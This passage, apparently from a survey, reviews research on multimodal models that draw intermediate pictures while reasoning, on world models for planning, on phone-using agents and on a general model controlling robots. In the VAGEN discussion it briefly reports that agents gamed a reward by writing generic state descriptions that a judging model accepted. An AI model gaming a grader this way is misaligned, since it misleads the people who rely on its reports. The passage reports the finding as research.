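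### When to abandon a drawing

A small average effect can result from large gains and losses that nearly cancel. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Guides You How to Draw*, studied two versions of BAGEL that other teams had fine-tuned to draw while reasoning, Bagel-Canvas on mathematics and Bagel-Zebra-CoT on a broader mixture. Each time a model started to draw, they also ran a copy that skipped the drawing and continued in text. For Bagel-Canvas on a set of maths problems, drawing turned a wrong answer into a right one in 27.1% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 25.5%.

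Those figures alone don't prove that the drawings affected the model's answers, because the two rates would also be about equal if the drawings had no effect and the answers varied from one attempt to the next. Over 16 attempts at each problem, 40.5% of problems had at least one helpful drawing and at least one harmful one.

Better evidence comes from a method, AdaViG, that predicts which drawings will do harm and abandons them early. It uses the network's attention weights, which set how much each part of the sequence contributes to computing another part. After 5 of the 50 steps that turn noise into a picture, it measures how much the emerging drawing draws on the text so far (T) and on the input picture (P), and calculates

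I = T / (T + P)

A low I suggests that the model has no clear written plan for what to draw. F is the part of P that comes from the representation BAGEL uses to read pictures, and a low F suggests that the drawing is drifting away from the original diagram. The method abandons a drawing only if both are low, which for Bagel-Canvas means I below 0.6 and F below 0.01. For example, if T = 0.02, P = 0.03 and F = 0.005, then I is 0.4, so the drawing stops and the model continues in text.

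Average accuracy on five sets of maths problems rose from 47.1% to 50.5% for Bagel-Canvas and from 43.9% to 47.0% for Bagel-Zebra-CoT, and the computation spent on images fell by 32% and 57%. For Bagel-Canvas, Gao and colleagues also tried cruder policies on three of the sets:

| Accuracy (%) | MathVista | WeMath | DynaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every drawing | 77.9 | 35.3 | 42.3 |
| Drop half at random | 77.4 | 35.6 | 42.9 |
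| Drop every drawing | 76.9 | 34.1 | 42.7 |
| AdaViG | 81.3 | 38.8 | 48.0 |

Even in a model trained to draw for mathematics, drawing every time raised the score by only 0.6 points on average over never drawing, while using the two signals to choose raised it by 4.8. The signals therefore seem to separate good drawings from bad ones, and Gao and colleagues had tuned the thresholds on a different set of problems.

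The DynaMath result is hard to explain, though. Bagel-Canvas makes only about 0.3 drawings per problem on DynaMath, and AdaViG cut the computation on images by 75%, so fewer than one problem in ten can have kept a finished drawing. Yet the model scored 5.3 points higher than it did without drawings. To account for the whole gain, the finished drawings would have had to correct the model's answer in most of the problems where they appeared. Some of the gain may come from elsewhere, perhaps from the model starting again in text after abandoning a drawing.

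### Drawings that the model ignores

A drawing can also fail to help because the model doesn't use it when answering. *How and What to Imagine?* (Yang, Sikarwar and colleagues, 2026) traced this to ordinary fine-tuning. Suppose a training example contains two photographs of a room, a question about which side of the sofa the lamp is on, a correct panorama of the room, and the answer. Training pushes the model to reproduce the panorama and to give the right answer. But the photographs already contain everything needed to answer, so the model can learn the two skills separately and never use the panorama.

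View Dropout blocks this shortcut during training. It hides a rectangle covering half of one photograph while the model computes its answer. The model can still see both photographs in full while it draws the panorama. If the lamp is in the hidden part, the model can find it only in its own drawing. View Dropout hides the rectangle in both of BAGEL's representations of the photograph. It hides nothing for the first 500 training steps, because the model must first learn to draw something useful, and then phases the hiding in over the next 1,500.

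Yang and colleagues fine-tuned BAGEL on 7,921 questions about computer-generated rooms and tested it on five benchmarks made for other purposes, mostly of real scenes. They compared three kinds of drawing.

| Average accuracy on the five benchmarks (%) | Ordinary training | View Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Panorama of the room | 37.6 | 40.0 |
| View from a high corner of the room | 37.3 | 38.0 |
| Both photographs side by side, with matching objects marked | 35.2 | 36.1 |

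BAGEL scored 33.3% before this training, 35.1% after training to answer directly, and 32.7% after training to reason in text. To check that the model now used its panorama, Yang and colleagues let it finish the drawing, then blocked access to it while the model answered. Blocking access hardly changed accuracy after ordinary training, but lowered it substantially on most of the benchmarks after View Dropout.

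The panorama worked best because it is useful and BAGEL can draw it. Yang and colleagues gave correct images of each kind to a larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B. The panorama raised its accuracy by 10.8 points and the corner view by 2.9, while the marked photographs lowered it by 0.8. When the larger model was given BAGEL's own drawings, the panorama left overall accuracy unchanged, the corner view lowered it by 0.7 points and the marked photographs lowered it by 1.8. BAGEL's corner views looked plausible but could put objects in the wrong places. Its panoramas still raised accuracy by 6.7 points on questions about direction, but lowered it by 13.7 on questions about which object appears in both photographs.

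View Dropout gives a modest gain that depends on the model. On SenseNova-U1, a second unified model, ordinary training with panoramas lowered the average from 35.1% to 34.2%, and View Dropout raised it to 36.7%. But on the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison, it beat training to answer directly by only half a point. The written baseline could also have been stronger. Another model wrote its training explanations from the pictures and the answers, and Yang and colleagues say that these were often imprecise. The explanations could have used coordinates, because the software that built the rooms had the exact position of everything in them.

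### Drawing, checking and correcting

Training on one skill can carry over to another. In *UniT*, Chen, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned BAGEL on about 12,000 records of other models generating an image, checking it against the request, and editing it until it was right. They then tested it on MIRA, which has difficult visual problems in geometry, physics, puzzles, and cause and effect, allowing it up to ten images per answer. If the model stopped early, the program added "Let's edit the image" to make it continue.

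Training raised BAGEL's accuracy from 7.5% to 11.5%. The paper calls this a 53% improvement, measured relative to the original score. The original BAGEL scored 9.2% when it reasoned in text, and GPT-5 scored 16.5%, so drawing brought the small model's score closer to the larger one's. Leaving the checking steps out of the training data lowered the score to 9.6%, so much of the gain seems to come from learning to inspect an image and say what is wrong with it. Before the training, BAGEL couldn't work this way because its images deteriorated as they accumulated, and it described the image that had been requested instead of the one it had drawn.

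### Why the results disagree

Fine-tuning is the most obvious difference between the studies. As released, BAGEL lost accuracy on eight of Yu and colleagues' ten tasks. After training on worked solutions, it did better with pictures than with text on four of the seven tasks in VisWorld-Eval. Yu and colleagues' pairs lost accuracy on both SAT and visual search, while the unified model in *Bridging Interleaved Multi-Modal Reasoning as a Unified Decision Process*, which was post-trained for this kind of reasoning, gained on both.

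Training alone is not enough, however. Bagel-Zebra-CoT had trained on 182,000 examples that mix text and images, but it scored 26.8% on Yang and colleagues' benchmarks, well below BAGEL without that training. *ThinkMorph-SSL* (2026) replaced the model's own drawings with verified correct images on 500 spatial questions. Even this did not help, and the paper concludes that a model must learn both to make images and to use what they show. *SenseNova-U1.5* reports considerable progress over an earlier model on problems that call for a drawing, but comparing two models doesn't isolate the effect of the drawing.

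Some strong models can use a good image without special training. Zhu and colleagues gave models pictures of puzzles with a correct grid and coordinates added. On hard mazes, Qwen3.6-Plus went from solving none to solving 98%. On hard Sokoban puzzles, GPT-5.4 went from 2% to 58%. BAGEL rose only from 5% to 15% on easy mazes and solved no medium or hard puzzles of any type. Poor image reading therefore explains much of the failure of small unified models, and fine-tuning may help them mainly by teaching them to read one kind of picture. The result also supports those who favour coordinates, because the added grid makes it easier to write down where everything is.

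A model that reads images well is also easier to mislead. Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen models of different sizes on 20 easy mazes, varying the image given with each maze.

| Accuracy on easy mazes (%) | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 25.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 |
| With a correct grid | 90.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| With a grid drawn by Nano Banana 2 | 45.0 | 58.3 | 83.3 |
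| With a picture from another maze | 5.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The wrong maze hurt Qwen3.6-Plus more than pure noise, which left it at 60%. For simplicity, suppose a generator always draws either the correct grid or the wrong maze. Qwen3.6-Plus gains 30 points from the correct grid and loses 55 from the wrong maze, so drawing helps on average only if the generator is right more than 55/85, or about 65%, of the time. The threshold is 56% for Qwen3.5-27B and 24% for Qwen3.5-9B. A strong model gains less from a correct image and loses more from a wrong one, which may be why Gemini lost the most in Yu and colleagues' study.

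The type of task is a better guide to when generated images will hurt a model's answers than to when they will help. If the answer is a small detail of a photograph, a generated image can at best copy the detail, and often spoils it. Generated images can help more when the question is about something the input doesn't show, such as the far side of a stack of cubes or the whole of a room seen in two photographs. Even then, the form of the image affects the result. When Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 choose one move at a time and showed it a correct picture after each, its score on hard mazes fell from 74% to zero. With a single labelled picture at the start instead, it scored 72%.

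## Does the gain come from training on images or from drawing them?

A model fine-tuned to draw while it reasons trains on examples that contain pictures, which may teach it something about space, and then draws its own pictures when it answers. If accuracy rises, either the training pictures or the drawing could be responsible. Someone who learned geometry by drawing hundreds of figures may later solve a problem without drawing one, and the same could be true of a model. Images would then be useful as training material, but the model could answer in text, which is usually much faster.

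The benefit in training is how much learning with images improves a model's answers when it doesn't draw. The benefit in use is the further improvement from drawing while it answers. Measuring the benefit in use requires testing the same trained model with drawing switched on and off. Wu and colleagues compared BAGEL trained with pictures to BAGEL trained with text, which changed both the training and whether the model drew, so their comparison can't separate the two benefits.

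### ThinkMorph

Gu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkMorph*, fine-tuned BAGEL on about 25,000 worked solutions that mix text and pictures. For a maze, the picture shows the route in red. For a jigsaw, it shows the pieces rearranged. For questions about charts or small objects in photographs, it marks the relevant region of the original image.

They also trained versions of BAGEL on the same problems with only the pictures or only text, which GPT-4.1 wrote. On mazes, BAGEL scored 0.8% before training, 49.2% after training on text, 85.5% after training on pictures and 86.7% after training on both. On jigsaws, it scored 35.0% before training, 63.5% with text, 61.3% with pictures and 73.8% with both. On charts, training on text alone did slightly better than training on both, at 81.7% compared with 79.8%. The final model, trained on all four kinds of problem, beat BAGEL by an average of 20.7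 points over nine sets of questions.

Each version answered in the medium it had trained in, so these scores don't show whether ThinkMorph needed to draw. One result suggests it might not have. A version trained only on mixed solutions still answered in text alone 5.3% of the time. It got 81.3% of those answers right, compared with 74.0% when it answered the same questions with drawings.

### Taking the pictures away

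*Visual-OPSD* (June 2026) ran the test that Gu and colleagues left out, disabling drawing in the trained ThinkMorph model. The model's average over nine sets of questions fell only from 70.63% to 69.90%. Replacing each drawing with random noise made about as little difference. The table shows results for five of the nine sets, along with those of a version of BAGEL fine-tuned on text alone.

| Accuracy (%) | BAGEL trained on text | ThinkMorph, not drawing | ThinkMorph, drawing |
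|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 49.17 | 73.27 | 75.83 |
| Jigsaws (VisPuzzle) | 63.50 | 76.25 | 77.50 |
| Jigsaws (BLINK) | 68.67 | 68.00 | 66.00 |
| Visual search | 56.02 | 64.92 | 67.01 |
| Charts | 81.66 | 76.80 | 78.00 |
| Average of all nine | 63.75 | 69.90 | 70.63 |

By these figures, training on images adds 6.15 points and drawing them adds 0.73. On mazes, where Gu and colleagues reported their largest gain, training adds 24.1 points and drawing adds 2.6.

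The first number is less reliable than the second. The text GPT-4.1 wrote differs from the text in ThinkMorph's mixed solutions, so some of the 6.15 points may come from better-written steps. The baseline is also harder to trust because the text-trained scores match Gu and colleagues' published ones to the second decimal on all six sets the two papers share, although *Visual-OPSD* presents them as averages of three new runs.

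The second number comes from one model tested both ways, but some of the sets are small, including one of only 120 mazes. If drawing changes the outcome of one question in five, the difference on the mazes has a standard error of √(0.2/120), or about 4 percentage points. On the same assumption, the standard error for the average of all nine sets is about 1 point. So the test rules out a large average benefit from drawing, but not one of 2 points.

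Noise did surprisingly little harm, given that the researchers also found that the text after a drawing attends almost entirely to that drawing, whatever it shows. One explanation is that ThinkMorph has often chosen an answer before it draws. In one jigsaw example, the model chose the wrong piece in its first written step, drew the completed picture to check, and then wrote that the piece fitted seamlessly.

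### Learning from pictures without drawing them

*Visual-OPSD* then asks whether ThinkMorph could learn still more from pictures and go on answering in text. The method uses two copies of the model. The student sees the question and the original picture and writes a solution. If it starts to draw, the program closes the image at once and the student carries on writing. The teacher, a slowly changing copy of the student, also sees the pictures from the correct worked solution. It writes nothing. At each token of the student's solution, it computes its own probabilities for what should come next, and training moves the student's probabilities p_S towards the teacher's p_T by reducing

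JSD(p_T, p_S) = ½ KL(p_T ‖ m) + ½ KL(p_S ‖ m), where m = ½(p_T + p_S)

Suppose the student has written "then turn" in a solution to a maze and gives "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each, while the teacher, which can see the route, gives "right" 0.9. The average m gives "right" 0.7, and the divergence is about 0.15 bits. It falls to zero as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's. The student has only the original maze, so it must learn to find the turn there to match the teacher.

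After this training, ThinkMorph averaged 74.03% without drawing, 3.40 points above the version that draws and 4.13 above the same model before the extra training. It took 10.0 seconds per question, compared with 142.8 for the version that draws. Its gains over that version were largest on the BLINK jigsaws (11.3 points), mazes (10.0) and VisPuzzle (8.5), but it scored 2.1 points lower on visual search. In one visual search question, the drawing put a box round a shark and made it clear that the belly was outside the photograph.

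The teacher's pictures came from the correct solutions, and for a maze the correct picture contains the answer. A teacher given the route as a written list of moves might have trained the student just as well. Zhao and colleagues used written solutions when they introduced the technique earlier in 2026. The results show that correct pictures can help train a model that answers in text, but they don't show that pictures work better than words.

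### What the pictures add to the teaching

As a control, the researchers repeated the training with random noise in place of the teacher's pictures. The model trained with noise scored 0.40 points above the text-trained BAGEL, while the model trained with pictures scored 10.28 points above it. The researchers take this as evidence that the content of the pictures produced the gain.

The 10.28 points overstate that gain because the text-trained model started as BAGEL, while the noise-taught and picture-taught models started as ThinkMorph, which already scored 69.90% without drawing. Noise lowered ThinkMorph's score by 5.75 points and real pictures raised it by 4.13. Teaching with noise may simply be harmful, so a fairer control would give the teacher no extra picture.

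*SelfThinker* (Chen and Huang, 2026) ran both controls on ThinkMorph, using the model's own drawings instead of ready-made ones. The model made six drawings for each problem, and a frozen copy of it measured how much each one raised the probability of the correct answer. The method kept the best drawing only if it beat nearly all of a set of drawings made for other problems. It showed this drawing to the teacher but not to the student.

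| Teacher sees | Average over seven sets (%) | Gain over ThinkMorph without drawing |
|---|---|---|
| No extra picture | 60.7 | +8.0 |
| Random noise | 61.8 | +9.1 |
| The selected drawing | 64.0 | +11.3 |

Most of the gain appeared even when the teacher had no useful picture. The selected drawings added 3.3 points over no picture and 2.2 over noise. These margins may be too large, because their score of 64.0 was the best of 13 training runs, which averaged 62.4. With that average, the margins would be 1.7 and 0.6 points, if the controls' scores are typical.

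Part of the explanation is that ThinkMorph often stops at the point where it would have drawn. In Chen and Huang's tests, it gave a final answer before that point on only 32% to 73% of questions, depending on the question set. Its accuracy on mazes without drawing was 1.2% in their tests but 73.27% in *Visual-OPSD*, which used a smaller sample. Teaching the model to finish its answers would therefore raise its score a lot, with or without pictures.

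Chen and Huang reply that accuracy also rose on questions that ThinkMorph had already managed to answer, for instance from 35.3% to 66.8% on visual search. They also report that the selected drawings beat the controls by 10.7 to 23.3 points on tests with a shorter limit on reasoning. So the model probably learned something from the drawings, though less than the main reported gain suggests.

### Teaching a model that cannot draw

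The same idea works with a vision-language model. *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space* describes a method called V2T, which first fine-tunes Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 23,000 worked solutions with intermediate pictures. This model then serves as the teacher for a student that learns to write the same solutions without the pictures while matching the teacher's probabilities. If a picture corresponds to part of the original image, as a close-up does, the training also pushes the student to attend to that part.

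On 800 new problems, including Tetris puzzles and visual search, the student got 75.5% right and the teacher 61.2%. The teacher had trained with a picture for each step but had none during testing, because it couldn't make them, so the result doesn't show that text beats pictures.

A more useful comparison is with a model trained on the same solutions without any pictures, and the researchers made one on a broader set of questions. The untrained model averaged 57.8%, the text-trained model 56.2% and the teacher 54.9%. The student reached 57.1% by matching the teacher's probabilities, and 61.8% when it also learned where to look. Almost all of the benefit came from the attention training, and most of that was on visual search and very large photographs. The student might have learned where to look as well from coordinates of the right region as it did from a close-up.

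These results come from a single training run, and they depend on how strongly the training weights the two signals from the teacher. The other three settings scored between 56.2% and 56.7%, about the same as text training.

They also gave a model the first few steps of a correct solution, with or without its pictures, and let it finish. On counting problems, after three steps, it scored 64% with pictures and 56% without them. After seven steps, it scored 60% with pictures and 66% without them. Both versions kept the written steps, which often describe what the pictures show, so the later pictures may have added little except distraction.

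### More practice at drawing

*ThinkMorph-SSL*, from November 2026, instead trains BAGEL to draw better. In the first stage, the model receives about 271,000 damaged pictures, such as scrambled, greyed or noisy ones, and no instructions. It describes each picture, draws the repaired version and describes the result. In the second stage, it learns from about 180,000 worked solutions with pictures.

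The repair stage added an average of 6.49 points on three representative benchmarks, compared with the second stage alone. So a model can benefit from practice at making pictures unrelated to the questions it will face. The gain comes from training, but all of these models could still draw when they answered, so it may also depend on drawing.

The paper's main result is a gain of 11.33 points across twelve benchmarks over BAGEL reasoning in text, which often ended without an answer on the hardest spatial questions. When BAGEL answers immediately instead, it does better than the final model on four of the twelve. The average gain over the better of BAGEL's two scores on each benchmark is 4.9 points.

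The researchers also looked at whether drawings help the finished model, which decides for itself when to draw. They sampled eight attempts at each of 150 test questions and compared attempts at the same question. Accuracy was 31.3% with a drawing and 18.5% without one. They acknowledge that this comparison can't show that the drawing caused the improvement. BAGEL gets 31.6% on the full benchmark by answering immediately, so 18.5% is suspiciously low, and the reasoning may have already gone wrong in the attempts without a drawing. Serious mistakes in a drawing also went with more wrong answers (67.8% compared with 47.4%), as one would expect if the model relies on what it draws. But a confusing question could cause both the bad drawing and the wrong answer.

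### The time it takes to draw

ThinkMorph takes 142.8 seconds per question, mostly because each picture needs 50 denoising steps. The retrained version in *Visual-OPSD* also writes shorter answers, averaging 201 tokens instead of 452, so some of its 14-fold time saving comes from the shorter text. Chen and Huang report that drawing takes 59 to 75 seconds per solution.

Drawing is getting faster. *ThinkMorph-SSL* reports that reusing computation between denoising steps cut the time for a visual-search question from 62.3 seconds to 21.3, with no loss of accuracy. Untrained BAGEL took 44.3 seconds to reason in text, so drawing a picture can be quicker than writing a long chain of thought. In ThinkMorph as released, though, drawing takes over two minutes per question and raises average accuracy by less than a point.

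### Why the pictures matter so little

Text may be enough once the model has learned the skill. Chen and Huang tested this on 1,092 visual-search problems. ThinkMorph scored 45.9% with a selected drawing and 39.7% without it. After training on these problems, it scored 99.0% with the drawing and 98.9% without. A version trained only on mazes scored 92.9% both with and without the drawing, so memorization can't explain the result.

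Wu and colleagues' maze probe and V-Lens both recovered information from hidden states that was missing from the text, so we can't conclude that the words hold the state. Training on images may improve what the hidden states represent, while the written steps record only part of it. The results therefore count against the need to draw, but they support reasoning in hidden states as much as reasoning in text.

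Current models may also draw too badly for their pictures to help. On new mazes, Chen and Huang found that ThinkMorph's drawings lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by an average of 9.1, making that answer about 9,000 times less likely. A drawing of a different maze lowered the log-probability by 11.8. On visual search, a drawing's usefulness had almost no correlation (0.02) with whether the model answered correctly.

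Bad drawing is not the only problem, because even correct pictures help only some models. Zhu and colleagues found that adding a grid to mazes helped some strong models. But on the 500 spatial questions in *ThinkMorph-SSL*, BAGEL scored 42.0% with correct pictures and 47.4% when it reasoned in text. Small models also have to learn to use a picture, which Yang and colleagues' View Dropout was meant to teach, and ThinkMorph had no such training.

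The third possibility is that the benchmarks seldom need a new picture. In visual search and chart questions, ThinkMorph's drawings mostly put boxes or highlights on the original image, so they add no information. Mazes on a small grid are easy to describe in text.

*Oddin* (Ko, Kim and Kang, 2026) used seven tasks whose answers must be drawn, including joining numbered dots, solving a sliding puzzle and showing what happens to a chain of dominoes. SenseNova-U1.5 solved 39% of the problems when it reasoned in text before drawing its answer, and 52% when it also drew intermediate pictures. The intermediate pictures raised its score on four tasks, including joining dots (from 10% to 63%), and lowered it on the other three.

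Ko and colleagues then trained the model to replace each intermediate picture with a few hidden vectors, using its own correct solutions as examples. It solved 65% of the problems while drawing only the final picture, whereas the original drew about eight. Some of the gain may come from the extra training, because they did not train a text version on the same solutions. The model's score on joining dots fell to 49%, and they suspect this is because the hidden vectors don't record positions precisely.

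### An experiment to tell these explanations apart

The experiment would start with one unified model and two sets of worked solutions to the same problems. Both sets would contain the same reasoning, but one would record each state as a picture and the other as coordinates. Part of the input would stay hidden during training, so that the model had to use its record of the state. Half the problems would involve states that fit on a grid, and the other half irregular outlines or tangled ropes, which take many more digits to record as coordinates.

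The researchers would then test the picture-trained model on every question under four conditions: with no picture, with its own drawing, with a correct picture, and with the correct picture for a different problem. If text or hidden states are enough, the model should do as well with no picture as with a correct one, even on the rope problems. If poor drawing is the obstacle, a correct picture should help much more than the model's own. If the benchmarks are the problem, a correct picture should help on the rope problems and make little difference on the grid problems. Testing with the picture for a different problem would show whether the model was using the pictures, and comparing it with the model trained on coordinates would show whether the training had needed pictures.

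The test would have to be larger than most so far. If a picture changes the outcome of one question in five, getting the standard error down to 1 percentage point takes about 2,000 questions of each kind.

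## Do richer states improve planning and the prediction of other agents?

In most of the experiments so far, a model only had to answer a question. An agent that acts can observe the world again after each action and correct itself, but some mistakes are permanent, and a small error in its recorded state can spoil every later step. A state that suits question answering may therefore be too vague for acting, or contain detail that no action depends on.

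### A cup near the edge

To plan with a world model, an agent proposes several actions, predicts the state each would lead to, scores those states, and carries out the action with the best score. V-JEPA 2 planned this way using hidden states, and Hao and colleagues' method used written layouts of blocks.

Suppose a robot has to slide a tray onto a table that has a cup on it. It can push the tray in, which shoves the cup 30 mm towards the edge, or it can lift the cup out of the way first. The cup falls if its centre goes past the edge. The robot earns 10 points for getting the tray onto the table, loses 2 for the extra time if it lifts the cup, and loses 100 if the cup breaks.

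If the recorded state is "the cup is near the edge", and "near" means anything from 10 to 60 mm, all equally likely, pushing breaks the cup 40% of the time and scores 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −30 on average. Lifting the cup first scores 8, so the robot lifts it. If the recorded state is "the cup's centre is 45 mm from the edge", the robot predicts that 15 mm will remain after the push. Pushing then scores 10, so the robot pushes.

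When the robot can lift the cup, the measurement adds only 1.2 points to its average score. A robot that always lifts scores 8, while one that knows the distance can push in the 60% of cases where that is safe and lift in the rest, for an average of 9.2. If lifting were impossible, the robot would have to push or do nothing, and the measurement would raise its average score from 0 to 6. These gains depend on an accurate measurement. A robot that reads 45 mm when the true distance is 25 mm will break a cup that it would have kept intact with only the vague sentence.

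The precise state in this example is a sentence, so the example shows the value of precision but gives little evidence about whether pictures help. How much precision an agent needs depends on the decision. *World Models* describes an extreme case, MuZero, which reached superhuman performance in several domains with a learned model that predicts only what the program uses to plan.

### Predicting the next screen on a phone

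Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?*, compared several kinds of predicted state within the same agents, which carry out tasks on an Android phone by tapping, scrolling and typing. Xu and colleagues trained models to predict the next screen in four forms: a short text about what will change, a text describing the whole screen, code that a program renders into a picture, and a picture that an image generator draws directly. The agent proposed three actions, and the predicted results helped determine which one it carried out.

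One set of tests compared each step with a recorded correct action. The other required the agents to finish whole tasks in AndroidWorld, where apps respond to the agents' actions.

| Success (%) | Gemini 3 Flash, single steps | GPT-5.4, single steps | Gemini 3 Flash, whole tasks | GPT-5.4, whole tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 46.4 | 70.4 | 50.6 | 56.0 |
| Text, changes only | 52.8 | 69.5 | 66.6 | 63.8 |
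| Text, whole screen | 55.1 | 72.2 | 67.9 | 60.3 |
| Picture rendered from code | 71.6 | 74.7 | 53.4 | 58.6 |
| Picture from an image generator | 55.2 | 70.5 | not tested | not tested |

Rendered pictures did best on single steps, but text did best on whole tasks. Xu and colleagues attribute the reversal to unfamiliar apps. Their code model reproduced screens like those in its training data very well, but on unfamiliar screens it could miss small changes, especially when the agent was typing or editing text, and the picture gave a misleading impression of progress. Gemini 3 Flash used about 217,000 tokens per whole task with rendered pictures, 57,000 with short descriptions of what would change, and 1,200 without predictions.

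The single-step gain for Gemini 3 Flash looks too large. Its 71.6% score equals, to two decimal places, the share of steps on which at least one of its three proposals was right, and the two figures also match on each of the three kinds of test question. To reach that score, the agent would have had to pick a right proposal every time there was one. GPT-5.4's gain of 4.3 points is probably a better guide. The gains on whole tasks also need a control, because the unaided agents didn't choose among three proposals. On single steps, choosing among three without predictions added 4.0 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.6 for GPT-5.4.

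Predictions can also hurt performance. In a stronger agent set-up, Qwen3-VL-8B completed 57.2% of the tasks without predictions and between 51.1% and 55.2% with them, because a wrong prediction could lead the agent to abandon a correct action. Small agents also tended to propose the same action three times, so there were no alternatives to choose from.

The image generator had trouble with text. Its screens scored 32 and 34 out of 100 on measures of whether buttons and other elements were in the right places, while screens rendered from code scored 79 and 81. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026), a paper on desktop software, reports that agents did better with its model's predictions than with those of GPT-Image-1.5, although its model's images were less faithful. Knowing that a menu had opened helped the agents more than seeing the exact icons in it. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents*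 (2026) concludes from a similar mismatch between visual accuracy and usefulness that an agent should predict the effect of an action in hidden states, since drawing the whole next screen is more work than choosing an action requires.

Screens are easy to describe in text, though, because they consist largely of words and labelled boxes. A one-line description would probably not work as well for a towel or a tangled rope.

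### Sentences, grids and coordinates

Text can also describe states in several forms. In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to act. At each turn, the model saw a picture, described the current state, chose an action, and described the state it expected next. Different versions wrote these descriptions in ordinary sentences, as coordinates, or as a grid of symbols. One task was the frozen-lake game, in which the agent must cross a grid without stepping into a hole.

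| Success rate (%) | Sokoban | Frozen lake | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 61 | 71 | 91 |
| Coordinates | 28 | 63 | 94 |
| Grid of symbols | 49 | 49 | not tested |

Coordinates did surprisingly badly at Sokoban, even though they describe the state completely and briefly. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model couldn't read positions off the picture accurately, so the coordinates it wrote were often wrong. In the robot arm tasks, the prompt already listed where the objects were, and coordinates did slightly better than sentences. The three-point difference is probably a single attempt, since all the robot scores are multiples of one eighth, which suggests eight attempts at each of four skills. The pattern still agrees with the simulator results of Shi and colleagues, where supplying correct numbers helped a great deal.

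Writing states at all mattered more than their format. Averaged over five kinds of task, the model scored 0.28 when it only chose actions, 0.67 when it reasoned freely, and 0.76 when it had to write both the present and the expected state. Another version added a reward for written states that matched the true ones and changed how training divided credit between steps. It scored 0.82, and its success at Sokoban rose from 61% to 79%. The reward also led some agents to write generic descriptions that the judging model accepted but that contained little information about the scene.

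*SYMBOLIZER* (2026) uses a vision-language model to turn a picture into symbolic facts, then has a program search for a plan. This did much better than asking the model to plan directly. When a model plans directly, one wrong prediction can invalidate the rest of the plan. A search can still succeed from a slightly wrong starting state, as long as the facts relevant to the goal are right.

*STRIPS-WM* (2026) learns from pictures which facts must hold before an action and which facts the action changes, much like the rule that a block can move only if nothing sits on it. It succeeded every time on Blocksworld and on a real dinner-table task, where a search restricted to previously recorded moves succeeded 93.5% of the time. On a simulated version of the dinner table, its longer plans sometimes failed even though the learned rules reproduced every observed move, which shows that a world model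 can fit all its data and still be wrong about untried moves.

### Renderers, simulators and planners

Facts like "the fork is on the napkin" don't help predict how a cloth will fold, so many researchers want robots to predict video instead. The term "world model" covers these video generators and other things, and World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) sorts them by what they output. A renderer outputs pixels for people to look at. A simulator outputs the state, with geometry and physics that programs can compute with. A planner takes an observation and a goal and outputs an action.

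In the tray example, a renderer would show the table after the push, and a viewer would have to judge whether the cup was safe. A simulator would predict that the cup's centre ends up 15 mm from the edge. A planner would output "push". Only the simulator clearly fits Hu and Shu's definition of a world model, because the renderer predicts a view of the state and the planner may not predict anything.

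World Labs considers simulators the most important of the three because a scene's geometry and physics determine both its appearance and the consequences of actions in it. A renderer can produce a beautiful city that falls apart when someone tries to drive through it. The company's product, Marble, generates 3D scenes with solid surfaces for physics engines, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It also admits that data with explicit geometry are far scarcer than video, and that generated shapes can look right while having the wrong scale or intersecting themselves.

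Researchers have used video generators to plan by predicting the frames that would follow each proposed action. *World-in-World* (2025) tested many generators this way on four tasks and found large gaps between how good the video looked and how often the agent succeeded. According to *From Generation to Simulation*, success in those tests depended more on how faithfully the video followed the agent's commands than on visual quality. This makes sense for the cup, since a sharp video of the wrong push wouldn't help the agent choose how to push it. Further training on data from the tasks also improved the generators.

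*WorldArena* (2026) scored video generators on both how their videos looked and how well they obeyed physics. The commercial models Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the highest visual scores but gained little on measures that matter for robots. CogVideoX, an open model, also produced good-looking videos but lagged in physics and motion. Models built for robots did better on structure and interaction and followed the goal more closely.

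Small physical errors matter more in planning than in a film, because the agent acts on the predictions. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) warns that these errors accumulate over repeated predictions. For example, if a generator moves the cup 1 mm too far in each frame, the cup will be 30 mm out of place after 30 frames, an error as large as the whole push.

### GPT-6 Astra with robots

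A general-purpose model can also control a robot without a video generator. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests from October 2026 on 12 simulated benchmarks and eight real robots. GPT-6 Astra receives camera pictures and numbers describing the robot's position, writes the next movement without first drawing the expected outcome, and then looks at the result.

For most of the simulated tasks, the model first studied successful demonstrations and wrote notes, example movements and Python programs for its own use. It could also take up to ten times the usual number of steps. It solved 81.9% of RoboDojo, a set of tasks for robot arms, and 87.3% of DexJoCo, which requires dexterous hands. It solved more than 95% of several easier benchmarks. The extra steps roughly tripled its success rate on RoboDojo because it could detect a failed attempt and try again.

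The simulator stops while the model thinks, so the time limit doesn't include computing time. RoboDojo usually allows between 8 and 76 seconds of robot movement, but GPT-6 Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing.

The researchers also varied how the model expressed its movements on RoboDojo, with no demonstrations and the usual number of steps. It solved 18.1% of the tasks when it gave a direction and a distance, 15.6% when it gave the gripper's target position, and 9.7% when it set the angle of each joint. These formats can describe nearly the same movements, so the success rates differ mostly because some formats are harder to work out than others, which is Larkin and Simon's distinction applied to actions. The model solved 54.2% when it had demonstrations and could accept, change or reject movements proposed by the robot model π0.5, which solved 6.9% alone.

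On real robots, GPT-6 Astra worked from human-written instructions and technical information, without demonstrations. It succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up and place rigid objects, 9 of 23 attempts to find things while driving around, and 0 of 11 attempts to insert a plug. On one robot, it folded cloth in 2 of 4 attempts. It also showed some skill in choosing what to look at. When a two-armed robot had to put a flower into a vase, the camera on the arm holding the flower couldn't see the vase's mouth, so the model moved the other arm until that arm's camera could see it, then inserted the flower.

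Its failures suggest several different problems with its record of the world:

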